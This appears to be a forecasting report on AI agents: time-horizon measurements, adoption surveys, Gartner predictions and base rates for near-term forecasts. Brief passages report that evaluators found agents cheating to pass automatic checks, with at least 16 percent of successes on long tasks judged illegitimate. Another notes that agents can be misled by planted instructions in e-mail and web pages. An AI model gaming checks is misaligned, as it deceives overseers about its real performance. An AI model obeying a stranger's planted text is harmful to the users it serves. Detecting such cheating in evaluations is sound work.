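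Regulators also controlled the pace at which driverless cars were deployed. In California, a company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for driverless rides, and those permits don't apply in Texas. Gartner noted in 2024 that the use of autonomous vehicles was growing in some places despite restrictions and withdrawn licences.

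Even a safe and legal service can grow only as fast as its owner can buy cars. Waymo's plan for a million trips a day called for up to 20,000 cars, each making 50 trips. The cars need sensors, chargers, cleaners and somewhere to park, and the company has to prepare for the streets and weather of each new city.

### What carries over to software agents

Rare errors matter for software agents because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Increasing *p* to 99.9 percent raises these chances to 90 and 61 percent.

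The same reasoning shows how far a time horizon at 50 percent success can be from reliable work. If an agent's risk of failure is constant over the length of a task, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 24 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 7.7 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice and fix mistakes, for example by running tests on their code, whereas a car can't undo a collision. The formula is a better guide to irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file.

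Agents also have a worse security problem than self-driving cars. Few people try to trick a taxi, but an agent that reads e-mail and web pages will meet text written to mislead it. Security worries about agents date back to the first wave. In a 1994 article for The Economist, also in Elon University's collection, David Bennahum wrote that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus" because it does things on other people's computers that they may not want. Alonso (2002), in *AI and Agents*, listed security among the areas that needed work before people would accept agents everywhere. Language models have made the problem harder in one way, because an agent that can follow its user's instructions in plain English may also follow instructions from a stranger.

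The problem of accountability also carries over to AI agents. If an agent orders the wrong mortgage, the customer, the bank and the software company may each blame one of the others. BigDATAwire quotes Gartner as warning that agents without human oversight "could make important decisions quickly before anyone notices". A firm that fears this will keep a person in charge, which limits the savings but lets the firm start using agents before they are fully reliable.

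That option is the biggest difference from driverless taxis. A taxi service saves nothing on drivers until it can remove them, but a programmer can benefit from an agent that fails one time in five if checking its work takes less time than doing the work. Similarly, manufacturers sold millions of cars with driver assistance, such as steering that keeps the car in its lane, while driverless services were still in trials. Forecasts should therefore use shorter lags for supervised agents than for agents that work alone.

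Agents also avoid the cost of a fleet. A developer can release a new version to every customer on the same day without building cars or preparing for a new city, and most office work needs no licence. The computers that run agents cost money, but one data centre can serve customers worldwide. Because a bad update can reach everyone just as quickly, companies may hold some updates back.

The old databases of the 1990s are still an obstacle within individual firms. Language models help because they can operate software through the screens that people use, but each firm has to decide which systems an agent may enter and what it may change. Website owners may also prefer to keep agents out, for much the same reason that publishers saw little point in labelling their data for the Semantic Web. Agents have to be introduced firm by firm, as driverless services are introduced city by city, but firms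 don't have to wait for vehicles to be built.

### Two cases chosen for their delays

This report includes both histories because their delays are well known, so they can't supply a base rate. Even if only one autonomous technology in ten had taken more than a decade to reach customers, it would be easy to find two that did. Averaging the 30 years for software agents with the 13 years for paid driverless rides would also be meaningless, since another pair of cases could give a very different average.

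These cases show that a good demonstration and heavy investment are not enough to bring wide use within five years. They are weaker evidence of how much each obstacle contributed, because driverless cars faced safety, liability, regulation and cost all at once. Driverless metro trains help to separate these obstacles. They too can kill people and need official approval, but they have carried paying passengers since the early 1980s, on tracks that keep out most of the surprises a car meets on a street. This suggests that unpredictable surroundings caused much of the delay for cars, and that agents will work unsupervised sooner on narrow tasks inside a company's own systems than on the open web.

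## What AI agents can do and how widely they are used in 2026

Software agents now work but are not yet common, much like driverless cars, which carried passengers for years before many people could ride in one. The best agents can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person days. But far more organisations plan to use agents than use them today, and most companies report that AI has had no effect on their profits.

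### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can check the answers. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated to pass the automatic check.

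METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If *β* is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 6 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, slightly shorter than with a constant risk of failure. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

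A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The 50 percent success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the agent is much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can therefore get reliable work from such an agent if it learns which of its tasks the agent consistently completes.

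The human completion times probably make agents look more capable than they are, because METR's contractors have never seen the project before. A task that takes them two hours might take an employee who knows the code much less. A one-week horizon therefore means roughly the work a new hire could do in a week.

### The latest values and the trend

The longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours at the end of 2025 and about 12 hours by February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

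METR needed harder tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on a new set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

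Estimates of the doubling time have shortened, as the table shows. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets, and the last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| METR's January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR's fit as of October 2026 | 129 days (104–158) | 7.1-fold |
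| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first two rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for recent models by a fifth, but the estimate for the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days with either set. So the apparent acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the October figure. Its interval is wide, from fivefold to more than elevenfold growth a year, or about 25-fold to 130-fold over two years. It covers only uncertainty about the past trend, not the future shocks that Farmer and Lafond allowed for.

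### How solid the numbers are

The weakest part of the data is the human times for long tasks. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. Faisal notes that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data to see how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

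If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, every agent's time horizon is too long by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. For instance, METR might have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the recent progress. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

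Two other problems inflated some values. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly included an extra penalty term in its curve-fitting, which pulled the estimates away from the best fit. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and now lists about 12.

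The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth on METR's graph required little improvement in ability. This isn't much of a reason to expect a slowdown, because the best agents' horizons were past the easy range by the end of 2025 and have kept doubling since.

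### Work that a program can't check

Training by trial and error works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and agents are also strongest on those tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

METR's November update added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. There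 are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

In November OpenAI published figures on a larger sample of ordinary work, its own researchers' requests to its agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They did well at monitoring training runs (79 percent) but failed three times in four at complex programming for inference, the running of a finished model. A 46 percent success rate suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, ten to twenty times longer if the two sets of human times are comparable.

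*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is even wider at 80 percent success. Naam puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR-style estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, and this conversion adds its own error.

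An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions make no sense. If *β* is 1 and 15 percent of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which cuts its measured 80 percent horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Its 50 percent horizon shrinks by only 30 percent. If 20 percent of requests are impossible, the agent has no 80 percent horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the article, and they could account for a good part of the 33 and the 41, though probably not for the gap at 50 percent.

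Naam's other claim, which matters more for forecasts, is that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, METR's doubling time is too short for forecasting office work. But the data cover only five months at one company and use the more fragile success rate, so they aren't enough to be sure.

### The Remote Labor Index

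The Remote Labor Index is evidence of fast progress on work that people paid for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and had people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 6 projects, or 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the equivalent of 99 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

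The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and a single new model accounted for half of the latest score. A forecast that extended the trend from the other two models would have been far too low, much as forecasts for FrontierMath were before o3.

These results are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a 40-hour work week. An agent with that horizon and a *β* of 1 would complete 77 percent of 12-hour tasks on METR's tests. Half of the freelance projects took the freelancer less than about 12 hours, yet GPT-6 Astra completed about 21 percent of the projects. Many of the projects require judging images, sound or three-dimensional shapes, which METR's software tasks don't test. A horizon measured on code is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model does in other occupations.

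Freelance projects are also more self-contained than a job. The client writes a brief and attaches the files, and nobody expects the freelancer to know the team's past decisions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This result only shows whether a model met the standard, and a model can improve a lot without reaching it.

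### How many organisations use agents

Gartner found that 17 percent of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Enterprise DNA, a training company that summarised the survey, says these are the fastest-growing adoption plans Gartner has recorded for any emerging technology. Other surveys give very different figures because their respondents and questions differ.

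| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations surveyed by Gartner | Has deployed AI agents | 17% |
| Marketing technology leaders surveyed by Gartner | Is piloting agents or has implemented them | 81% |
| IT application leaders surveyed by Gartner | Is considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
| US businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau | Uses any AI | about 25% |

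The 81 percent figure, which Gartner (2025) published in October, includes pilots, which can be as small as two people using a free trial. Marketing departments also adopted AI writing tools early. The 15 percent figure, from a survey Gartner (2025) released a month earlier, includes people who were only considering agents. It is still low because the question was about agents that work without supervision. Only 7 percent of the managers in that survey strongly agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years, and 12 percent that they would replace applications.

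The Census figure comes from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), which reports a share above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, including the many with a handful of employees, while Gartner's respondents are mostly larger organisations. Any firm that uses agents is using AI, so the share of all US businesses with agents must be below a quarter. It is probably far below, because asking a chatbot to polish a letter also counts as using AI.

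### What firms planned and what they did

The 60 percent can't be checked yet because Gartner's two years aren't up. The Census Bureau's survey has been running longer, and it asks firms both whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months, so their expectations can be compared with later use.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, reported that 5.4 percent of firms used AI in February 2024 and that about 6.6 percent expected to by early autumn. The share that autumn was about 6 percent, so roughly half of the planned increase had happened on time. Because the planned increase was only 1.2 percentage points, sampling error could explain some of the shortfall. The share did pass the expected level, but late, and was above 9 percent by the summer of 2025.

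The Census Bureau then changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any part of the business. The broader question raised the figure at once, so a graph that joins the two versions shows a surge in late 2025 that comes mostly from the new wording. Under the new question, about 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, and about 22 percent expected to use it within six months. By December 2026, about a quarter used it. If use rose steadily in between, it reached 22 percent around the middle of the year, in line with firms' expectations.

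Firms therefore fell short of their plans in one case and probably met them in the other. Both figures are totals, so they don't show whether the firms with plans were the ones that followed through. Some may have dropped their plans while others started without one.

The plans in the Census data were also modest. Both times, firms expected the share using any AI to rise by about a fifth within six months. Gartner's respondents expect the share using agents, which need access to a firm's systems, to more than triple within two years. The Census record is only weak evidence about plans that ambitious.

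### Whether the use pays

The least encouraging figure comes from McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. In it, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. The figure covers all AI, not just agents, and relies on managers' impressions. Because the question was yes-or-no, the share would stay at 37 percent even if companies that already had gains doubled them. But the flat share is evidence against benefits spreading quickly to new companies.

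One would expect software to benefit from agents first. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. With a 180 percent increase, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

Releases may not have kept pace with the code because each release became bigger, or because the extra code was still waiting for review. But downloads didn't keep pace either, so users had not yet shown much demand for what the extra work produced.

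Marketing managers seem to be both hopeful and let down. In Gartner's October survey, 89 percent of those with agents in pilots or in use expected significant business benefits. Describing their experience so far, 45 percent said the agents their vendors offered fell short of the promised performance, and half said their organisation's technology and data weren't ready.

The strongest evidence of value comes from the AI companies. Newsroom America says METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published report was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check it. These companies are also unusual customers. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, and a firm that had to pay the market price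 for that would expect a large return.

### Where Gartner has placed AI

Gartner's placements over three years tell a slightly odd story.

| Year | Generative AI | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Just past the peak | Multiagent systems at the innovation trigger |
| 2025 | In the trough | AI agents at the peak |
| 2026 | AI as a whole in the trough all year, in Gartner's January forecast | AI agents at the peak |

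Today's agents run on generative AI, so Gartner's chart placed the same models in the trough as "generative AI" and at the peak as "AI agents". This is possible if the chart tracks what people expect, because a manager can be tired of chatbots and excited about agents. But the chart doesn't help predict whether demand for the models will fall. The leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, the year Gartner moved generative AI into the trough.

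AI agents have now spent two years at the peak of Gartner's hype cycle. Gartner doesn't say how long a peak lasts, so either a fall in enthusiasm in 2027 or another year at the peak would fit the cycle.

### Gartner's dated predictions

The predictions with deadlines are easier to check than the placements, at least in theory. The table lists the predictions about agents with deadlines from the end of 2026 to 2028.

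| Prediction | Made | Due | Could public data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Only with an agreed list of applications and a definition of an agent |
| More than 40% of agentic AI projects cancelled | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Not directly; a survey that followed the same firms could come close |
| A third of agentic AI implementations combine agents with different skills | August 2025 | 2027 | No; only surveys of users |
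| 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI | June 2025 | 2028 | As for the first |
| Agents make 15% of day-to-day work decisions | June 2025 | 2028 | No; nobody counts decisions |
| Agents outnumber human sellers ten to one | November 2025 | 2028 | No; agents have no natural unit |
| Fewer than 40% of sellers say agents improved their productivity | November 2025 | 2028 | Yes, with a survey of sellers |

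Only the first prediction is due this month, and it can't be judged right or wrong because Gartner gave a starting figure of less than 5 percent without listing the applications behind it. An outsider would have to decide whether a suite of twenty programs counts once or twenty times, and whether an agent counts if customers pay extra for it. Gartner itself has complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel older products as agents. The prediction may well have come true if those products count, but nobody outside Gartner can tell if they don't. A fair test would have been to list, say, the 200 best-selling business applications in August 2025 and check the same list in December 2026.

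Gartner's forecasts are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 it expected a third of enterprise applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later it expected 40 percent to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Either "agentic AI" is a much stricter term than "task-specific agents", or Gartner brought its forecast forward by more than a year in those two months. Anyone scoring the forecasts will have to treat them as separate claims, and the same evidence could show one to be right and the other wrong.

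Sceptics like to quote the cancellation forecast, which Gartner based on rising costs, unclear value and poor control of risks. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a project, and Gartner doesn't say which projects it is counting. The choice of projects matters a lot when a field is growing. If the total number of projects ever started triples each year, two-thirds of them are less than a year old at any deadline. If firms also take at least a year to give up on a project, they could have cancelled no more than a third by then, even if every project was going badly. If the count covers only projects that existed in June 2025, they will have had two and a half years to fail, and 40 percent is much easier to reach.

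Both forecasts about sellers come from the same Gartner (2025) announcement, but only the one about productivity is worth checking. The ten-to-one ratio reflects software design more than selling, because a company can turn one agent into ten by giving each step of a sale its own program. The productivity forecast can be checked with a survey that has a fixed question. However, it would also come true if most sellers had never used an agent, so a useful survey would include only those who had.

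## Base rates for near-term predictions about AI agents

Gartner's hype cycle chart puts AI agents at the peak, and many people read that as a warning. The placement is a reason for pessimism only if Gartner gave it to a larger share of the technologies that later failed than of those that succeeded. How much it should change a forecast depends on how much those two shares differ.

### What the label "at the peak" is worth

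Under Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of successful technologies that Gartner put at the peak, divided by the share of failed ones it put there. The table shows the new probability of success for three starting probabilities.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 40% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% | 43% |
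| 0.8 | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 24% | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 33% | 57% | 75% |

A forecaster who cuts the chance of success from 40 to 25 percent because a technology is "at the peak" is assuming that failures were twice as likely as successes to have peaked. No study has measured this, and a peak could be evidence for or against success. Some technologies succeed without a peak, which makes a peak a worse sign, while others fail because nobody notices them, which makes it a better one.

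The Economist estimates that six in ten technologies in the trough never recover. If every technology that peaks goes on to the trough, roughly 40 percent of those that peak succeed. If only 30 percent of all technologies succeed, the odds of success for those that peak are about 1.6 times the odds for all technologies, and the "peak" label should raise the forecast. The ratio is 1 if 40 percent of all technologies succeed, and about 0.67 if half do. Whether the label should raise or lower the forecast therefore depends on an overall success rate that nobody knows well, so the sensible default is to leave the forecast alone.

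The label also overlaps with evidence a forecaster already has. Gartner attributes the placement to market attention and to the gap between the few organisations that have deployed agents and the many that plan to. Anyone who has allowed for that gap and then lowers their forecast because agents are at the peak is counting the same survey twice. Gartner also says the individual technologies behind agents are spread across the whole curve, so a single label describes few of them.

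### Which past cases resemble AI agents

Several sets of past cases could supply a base rate for the prediction that, by the end of 2029, 30 percent of large firms will have agents doing day-long tasks without supervision.

| Reference class | Base rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies that Gartner tracks | about 40% reach the plateau | No deadline |
| Dated forecasts up to ten years ahead | 38–39% came true on time | Strict rule on dates, applied to all kinds of technology |
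| State of AI Report's predictions | 48% came true | They look only one year ahead |
| Companies' promises about self-driving cars | 0 of 7, or 11% after adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss | People remember these promises because they failed |

The prediction combines two events with different histories, so none of these reference classes fits all of it. First, an agent has to become able to do the work, and records of AI test scores are relevant to that. Then firms have to let it work alone, and the relevant records are those of business software and driverless cars.

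It is better to estimate the chances of capability and adoption separately and multiply them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that agents can reliably do such tasks in ordinary offices by 2028. If firms then adopted them as slowly as cities adopted driverless taxis, the chance of enough adoption might be 10 percent, and the prediction would have a probability of 8 percent. If firms adopted them like ordinary business software, the chance of enough adoption might be 40 percent, and the prediction would have a probability of 32 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the uncertainty is mostly about adoption. Raising the chance of capability from 80 to 100 percent adds at most 8 points, so even a very strong new test result should not change this forecast much.

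Supervised agents need another reference class, because a firm can use them while they still make mistakes. The four questions below are narrower than this prediction, and there is at least some data on each.

### Will an agent benchmark reach the median forecast within a year?

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the best score reached the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, missing only on SWE-bench Verified. Five cases are too few to estimate a base rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the 95 percent interval around the observed 80 percent would run from 28 to 99 percent. If the true chance were one half, four or more successes would still happen 19 percent of the time.

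They aren't independent either. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. One strong model can push up all five at once. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that *n* correlated ones are worth:

effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two outcomes. The five benchmarks provide as much information as 1.7 independent cases if *ρ* is 0.5, and only one if *ρ* is 1.

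The natural starting point is 50 percent, because a forecaster who gives a median considers a higher and a lower result equally likely. Suppose we hold that view about as firmly as if we had seen ten earlier benchmarks, five of which reached the median. The updated estimate is then:

(5 + 0.8 × 1.67) / (10 + 1.67) = 0.54

Someone with a weaker starting view, given only as much weight as two earlier benchmarks, would get 64 percent. A reasonable estimate is therefore between 54 and 64 percent.

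Two of the four successes, on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, were also very close. Slightly worse results would have made it two out of five.

The estimate should depend on the benchmark and on whose forecasts are used. The one miss was on the test whose score was already near its ceiling, so the chance of reaching the median forecast is perhaps 45 percent for such tests and 65 percent for ones with plenty of room to improve. Progress on the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, so if the median comes from a group with similarly bold expectations, the chance of reaching it is probably below one half. If people who guessed too low on hacking tests have since raised their forecasts, last year's four out of five is weak evidence about next year.

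### Will a year-ahead claim about AI come true?

State of AI Report's record is larger, with 33 full hits in 69 predictions. The usual approximation for the 95 percent interval is:

0.478 ± 1.96 × √(0.478 × 0.522 / 69) = 0.478 ± 0.118

The underlying hit rate is probably between 36 and 60 percent. The yearly hit rates run from two in ten to four in six, about as much variation as chance alone would produce, so there is no clear need to widen the interval to allow for predictions made in the same year tending to succeed or fail together.

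The starting estimate for a prediction about agents should depend more on its subject than on the average hit rate across all subjects. In a breakdown of the predictions from 2018 to 2024, State of AI Report lists 16 full hits in 26 predictions about industry and research (62 percent), and 5 in 16 about hardware, investment and geopolitics (31 percent). Chance could explain the gap, but the delays in other forecasts that depended on governments and investors fit the same pattern. The prediction "a major software firm will release an agent that files expense claims" should therefore start near 60 percent, and "two agent companies will merge" near 30 percent.

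Each condition added to a prediction also lowers its chance of coming true. Besides bad timing, the writers blame some misses on picking the right trend but the wrong company, as when they predicted the rise of on-device AI but named Apple. If a trend has an 80 percent chance of continuing, a 75 percent chance of then producing the event by the deadline, and an 80 percent chance of involving the named company, the prediction has a 48 percent chance of coming true. I chose those numbers to match the record. Leaving out the company's name would raise the chance to 60 percent.

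### How many organisations will have deployed agents by mid-2028?

Gartner's figure of 17 percent comes from a survey of 2,501 chief information officers (CIOs) and technology executives that Gartner (2025) carried out in May and June 2025. In October 2026, Gartner still described it as the share "today".

The "more than 60 percent" who expect to deploy agents within two years does not include the organisations that already had them. *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, a page by the software vendor Tray.ai, gives the breakdown: 17 percent had deployed agents, 42 percent planned to within 12 months and another 22 percent in the year after. The plans therefore add up to 64 percent, and if every organisation had kept to them, 81 percent would have agents by mid-2027. With a follow-through rate *f*, the forecast is:

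share in mid-2027 = 17 + 64f

A newer survey lets us estimate *f*. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that 37 percent have deployed agents and another 34 percent plan to within 12 months. The share that had deployed them rose by 20 points in a year when 42 percent had planned to start, so *f* was 20/42, or 48 percent. That is close to the one-half that the Census Bureau's data gave for firms' plans in 2024.

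The new survey ran from May to July 2026 and had 2,002 respondents (Gibson, 2026, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*). Sampling error alone puts *f* between about 41 and 54 percent. The two surveys also questioned different people, so 48 percent is a net figure. Some organisations may have started without a plan, offsetting others that dropped theirs.

| Follow-through | Share in mid-2027, from the 2025 survey | Share in mid-2027, from the 2026 survey |
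|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 48% | 48% | 53% |
| 75% | 65% | 63% |
| 100% | 81% | 71% |

Organisations have lowered their own expectations for mid-2027 by ten points (bottom row). Gartner says the new plans would effectively double deployment, but only if they all follow through. At last year's rate, the share of organisations that have deployed agents would rise by less than half.

A forecast for mid-2028 requires a guess about how many organisations plan to start using agents in the second year. In 2025, about 54 percent of the organisations with no agents and no plans for the next 12 months expected to start in the year after that. If the same is true now, another 16 percent of all organisations plan to start in the second year. If 48 percent of the organisations with plans for either year follow through, 61 percent of all organisations would have agents by mid-2028. Follow-through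 rates of 25 and 75 percent give 49 and 74 percent. A simpler method is to ignore plans and assume that 24 percent of the remaining organisations adopt agents each year, as they did last year. This gives 64 percent.

A fair forecast for the share in mid-2028 is therefore about 60 percent, with perhaps an 85 percent chance that it is at least half. The 85 percent is a judgement, but the share would stay below half only if follow-through fell to about a quarter.

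These numbers apply to the kind of organisation that answers Gartner's surveys. The share of all US businesses using any AI rose by about seven points during 2026, to a quarter. At that pace it would reach 39 percent by the end of 2028, and the share using agents has to be lower.

Limited use can also count as "deployed". Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue, and only 22 percent said their organisation had scaled AI across several business units or put it first in its plans. A figure like that is a sensible starting point for forecasts of wide use inside firms.

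### How long will time horizons be in one and three years?

We can apply the error formula from Farmer and Lafond's backtest to METR's trend by letting *y* stand for the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula's inputs are a starting level, a growth rate and an estimate of how much growth varies from year to year.

The best agents have a 50 percent time horizon of about 40 hours, meaning they succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR's fit as of October has this horizon doubling every 129 days, so its natural log grows at a rate *μ* of 1.96 a year. The fit covers models since 2023, so *m*, the number of years of data, is about 4.

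The yearly variation *K* is harder to estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In natural logs, this implies growth of 1.37 and 1.87 a year, and the rise from 5 to 40 hours during 2026 implies about 2.3. The standard deviation of the three rates is 0.47, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for *K*. With *θ* at 0.63, as in the backtest, the standard error of the forecast is 0.55 after one year and 1.41 after three.

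| Forecast from late 2026 | Median | 80 percent range | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 280 hours (7 working weeks) | 140 to 570 hours | 100 to 830 hours |
| Three years ahead | 14,000 hours (7 working years) | 2,400 to 87,000 hours | 900 to 230,000 hours |

The one-year forecast is useful, but the three-year range runs from about five months of work to more than a century, so it rules out very little. Even that range may be too narrow, because *K* was estimated from only three yearly figures. If *K* were 0.83, as it was for DNA sequencing in the backtest, the 95 percent range after three years would run from less than four weeks to about 700 years.

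The choice of trend changes the answer as much as the choice of reference class did earlier. The last column gives the chance that the horizon will exceed 160 hours (about a working month) in late 2027.

| Doubling time | Median in one year | Median in three years | Chance of more than 160 hours in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 days (half the current pace) | 110 hours | 760 hours | 23% |
| 196 days (all models since 2019) | 150 hours | 1,900 hours | 43% |
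| 129 days (models since 2023) | 280 hours | 14,000 hours | 85% |
| 3.6 months (METR's November update) | 400 hours | 41,000 hours | 95% |

The recent trends deserve more weight, since growth has sped up in each of the last two years. But steady acceleration also suggests that the model is wrong, because the model treats yearly differences as random shocks around a constant rate. If the growth rate rose by a fifth every year, the three-year median would be about 50,000 hours, still within the 80 percent range. The formula therefore allows for moderate acceleration but not explosive growth.

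Such a forecast would also be hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and nobody will pay professionals to spend seven years on a test task. A question about 2029 will probably need a different measure. These horizons are also for 50 percent success on software tasks, and they may be much shorter for more reliable work or for other office work.

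### Whether past technologies are a guide at all

Some forecasters think base rates from earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI agents, because no earlier technology could help invent its own successor. Others reply that people have always had reasons to think their technology was different.

One reason for caution is the long gap between demonstrations and wide use, as with driverless cars. The latest surveys of AI's value are consistent with such a gap. Gibson reports that only 13 percent of CIOs say their organisation has had significant or transformational value from AI, and that the chance of a given use succeeding has stayed at one in five while the number of uses has grown. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, which suggests that the models' limitations, rather than customers' slowness to adopt them, explain part of the gap.

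Other forecasters have underestimated AI. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for long timelines, once told technology podcast host Patel that human-level AI was three decades away. In another conversation, published by Epoch AI, Erdil admitted being too pessimistic about mathematics and the leading companies' revenue. But not everyone's forecasts were too low. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by that August, and the agents did not come close. The forecasts that were too low came mostly from people who expected slow progress, so the assumption that AI always beats forecasts is a poor basis for correcting an optimist's.

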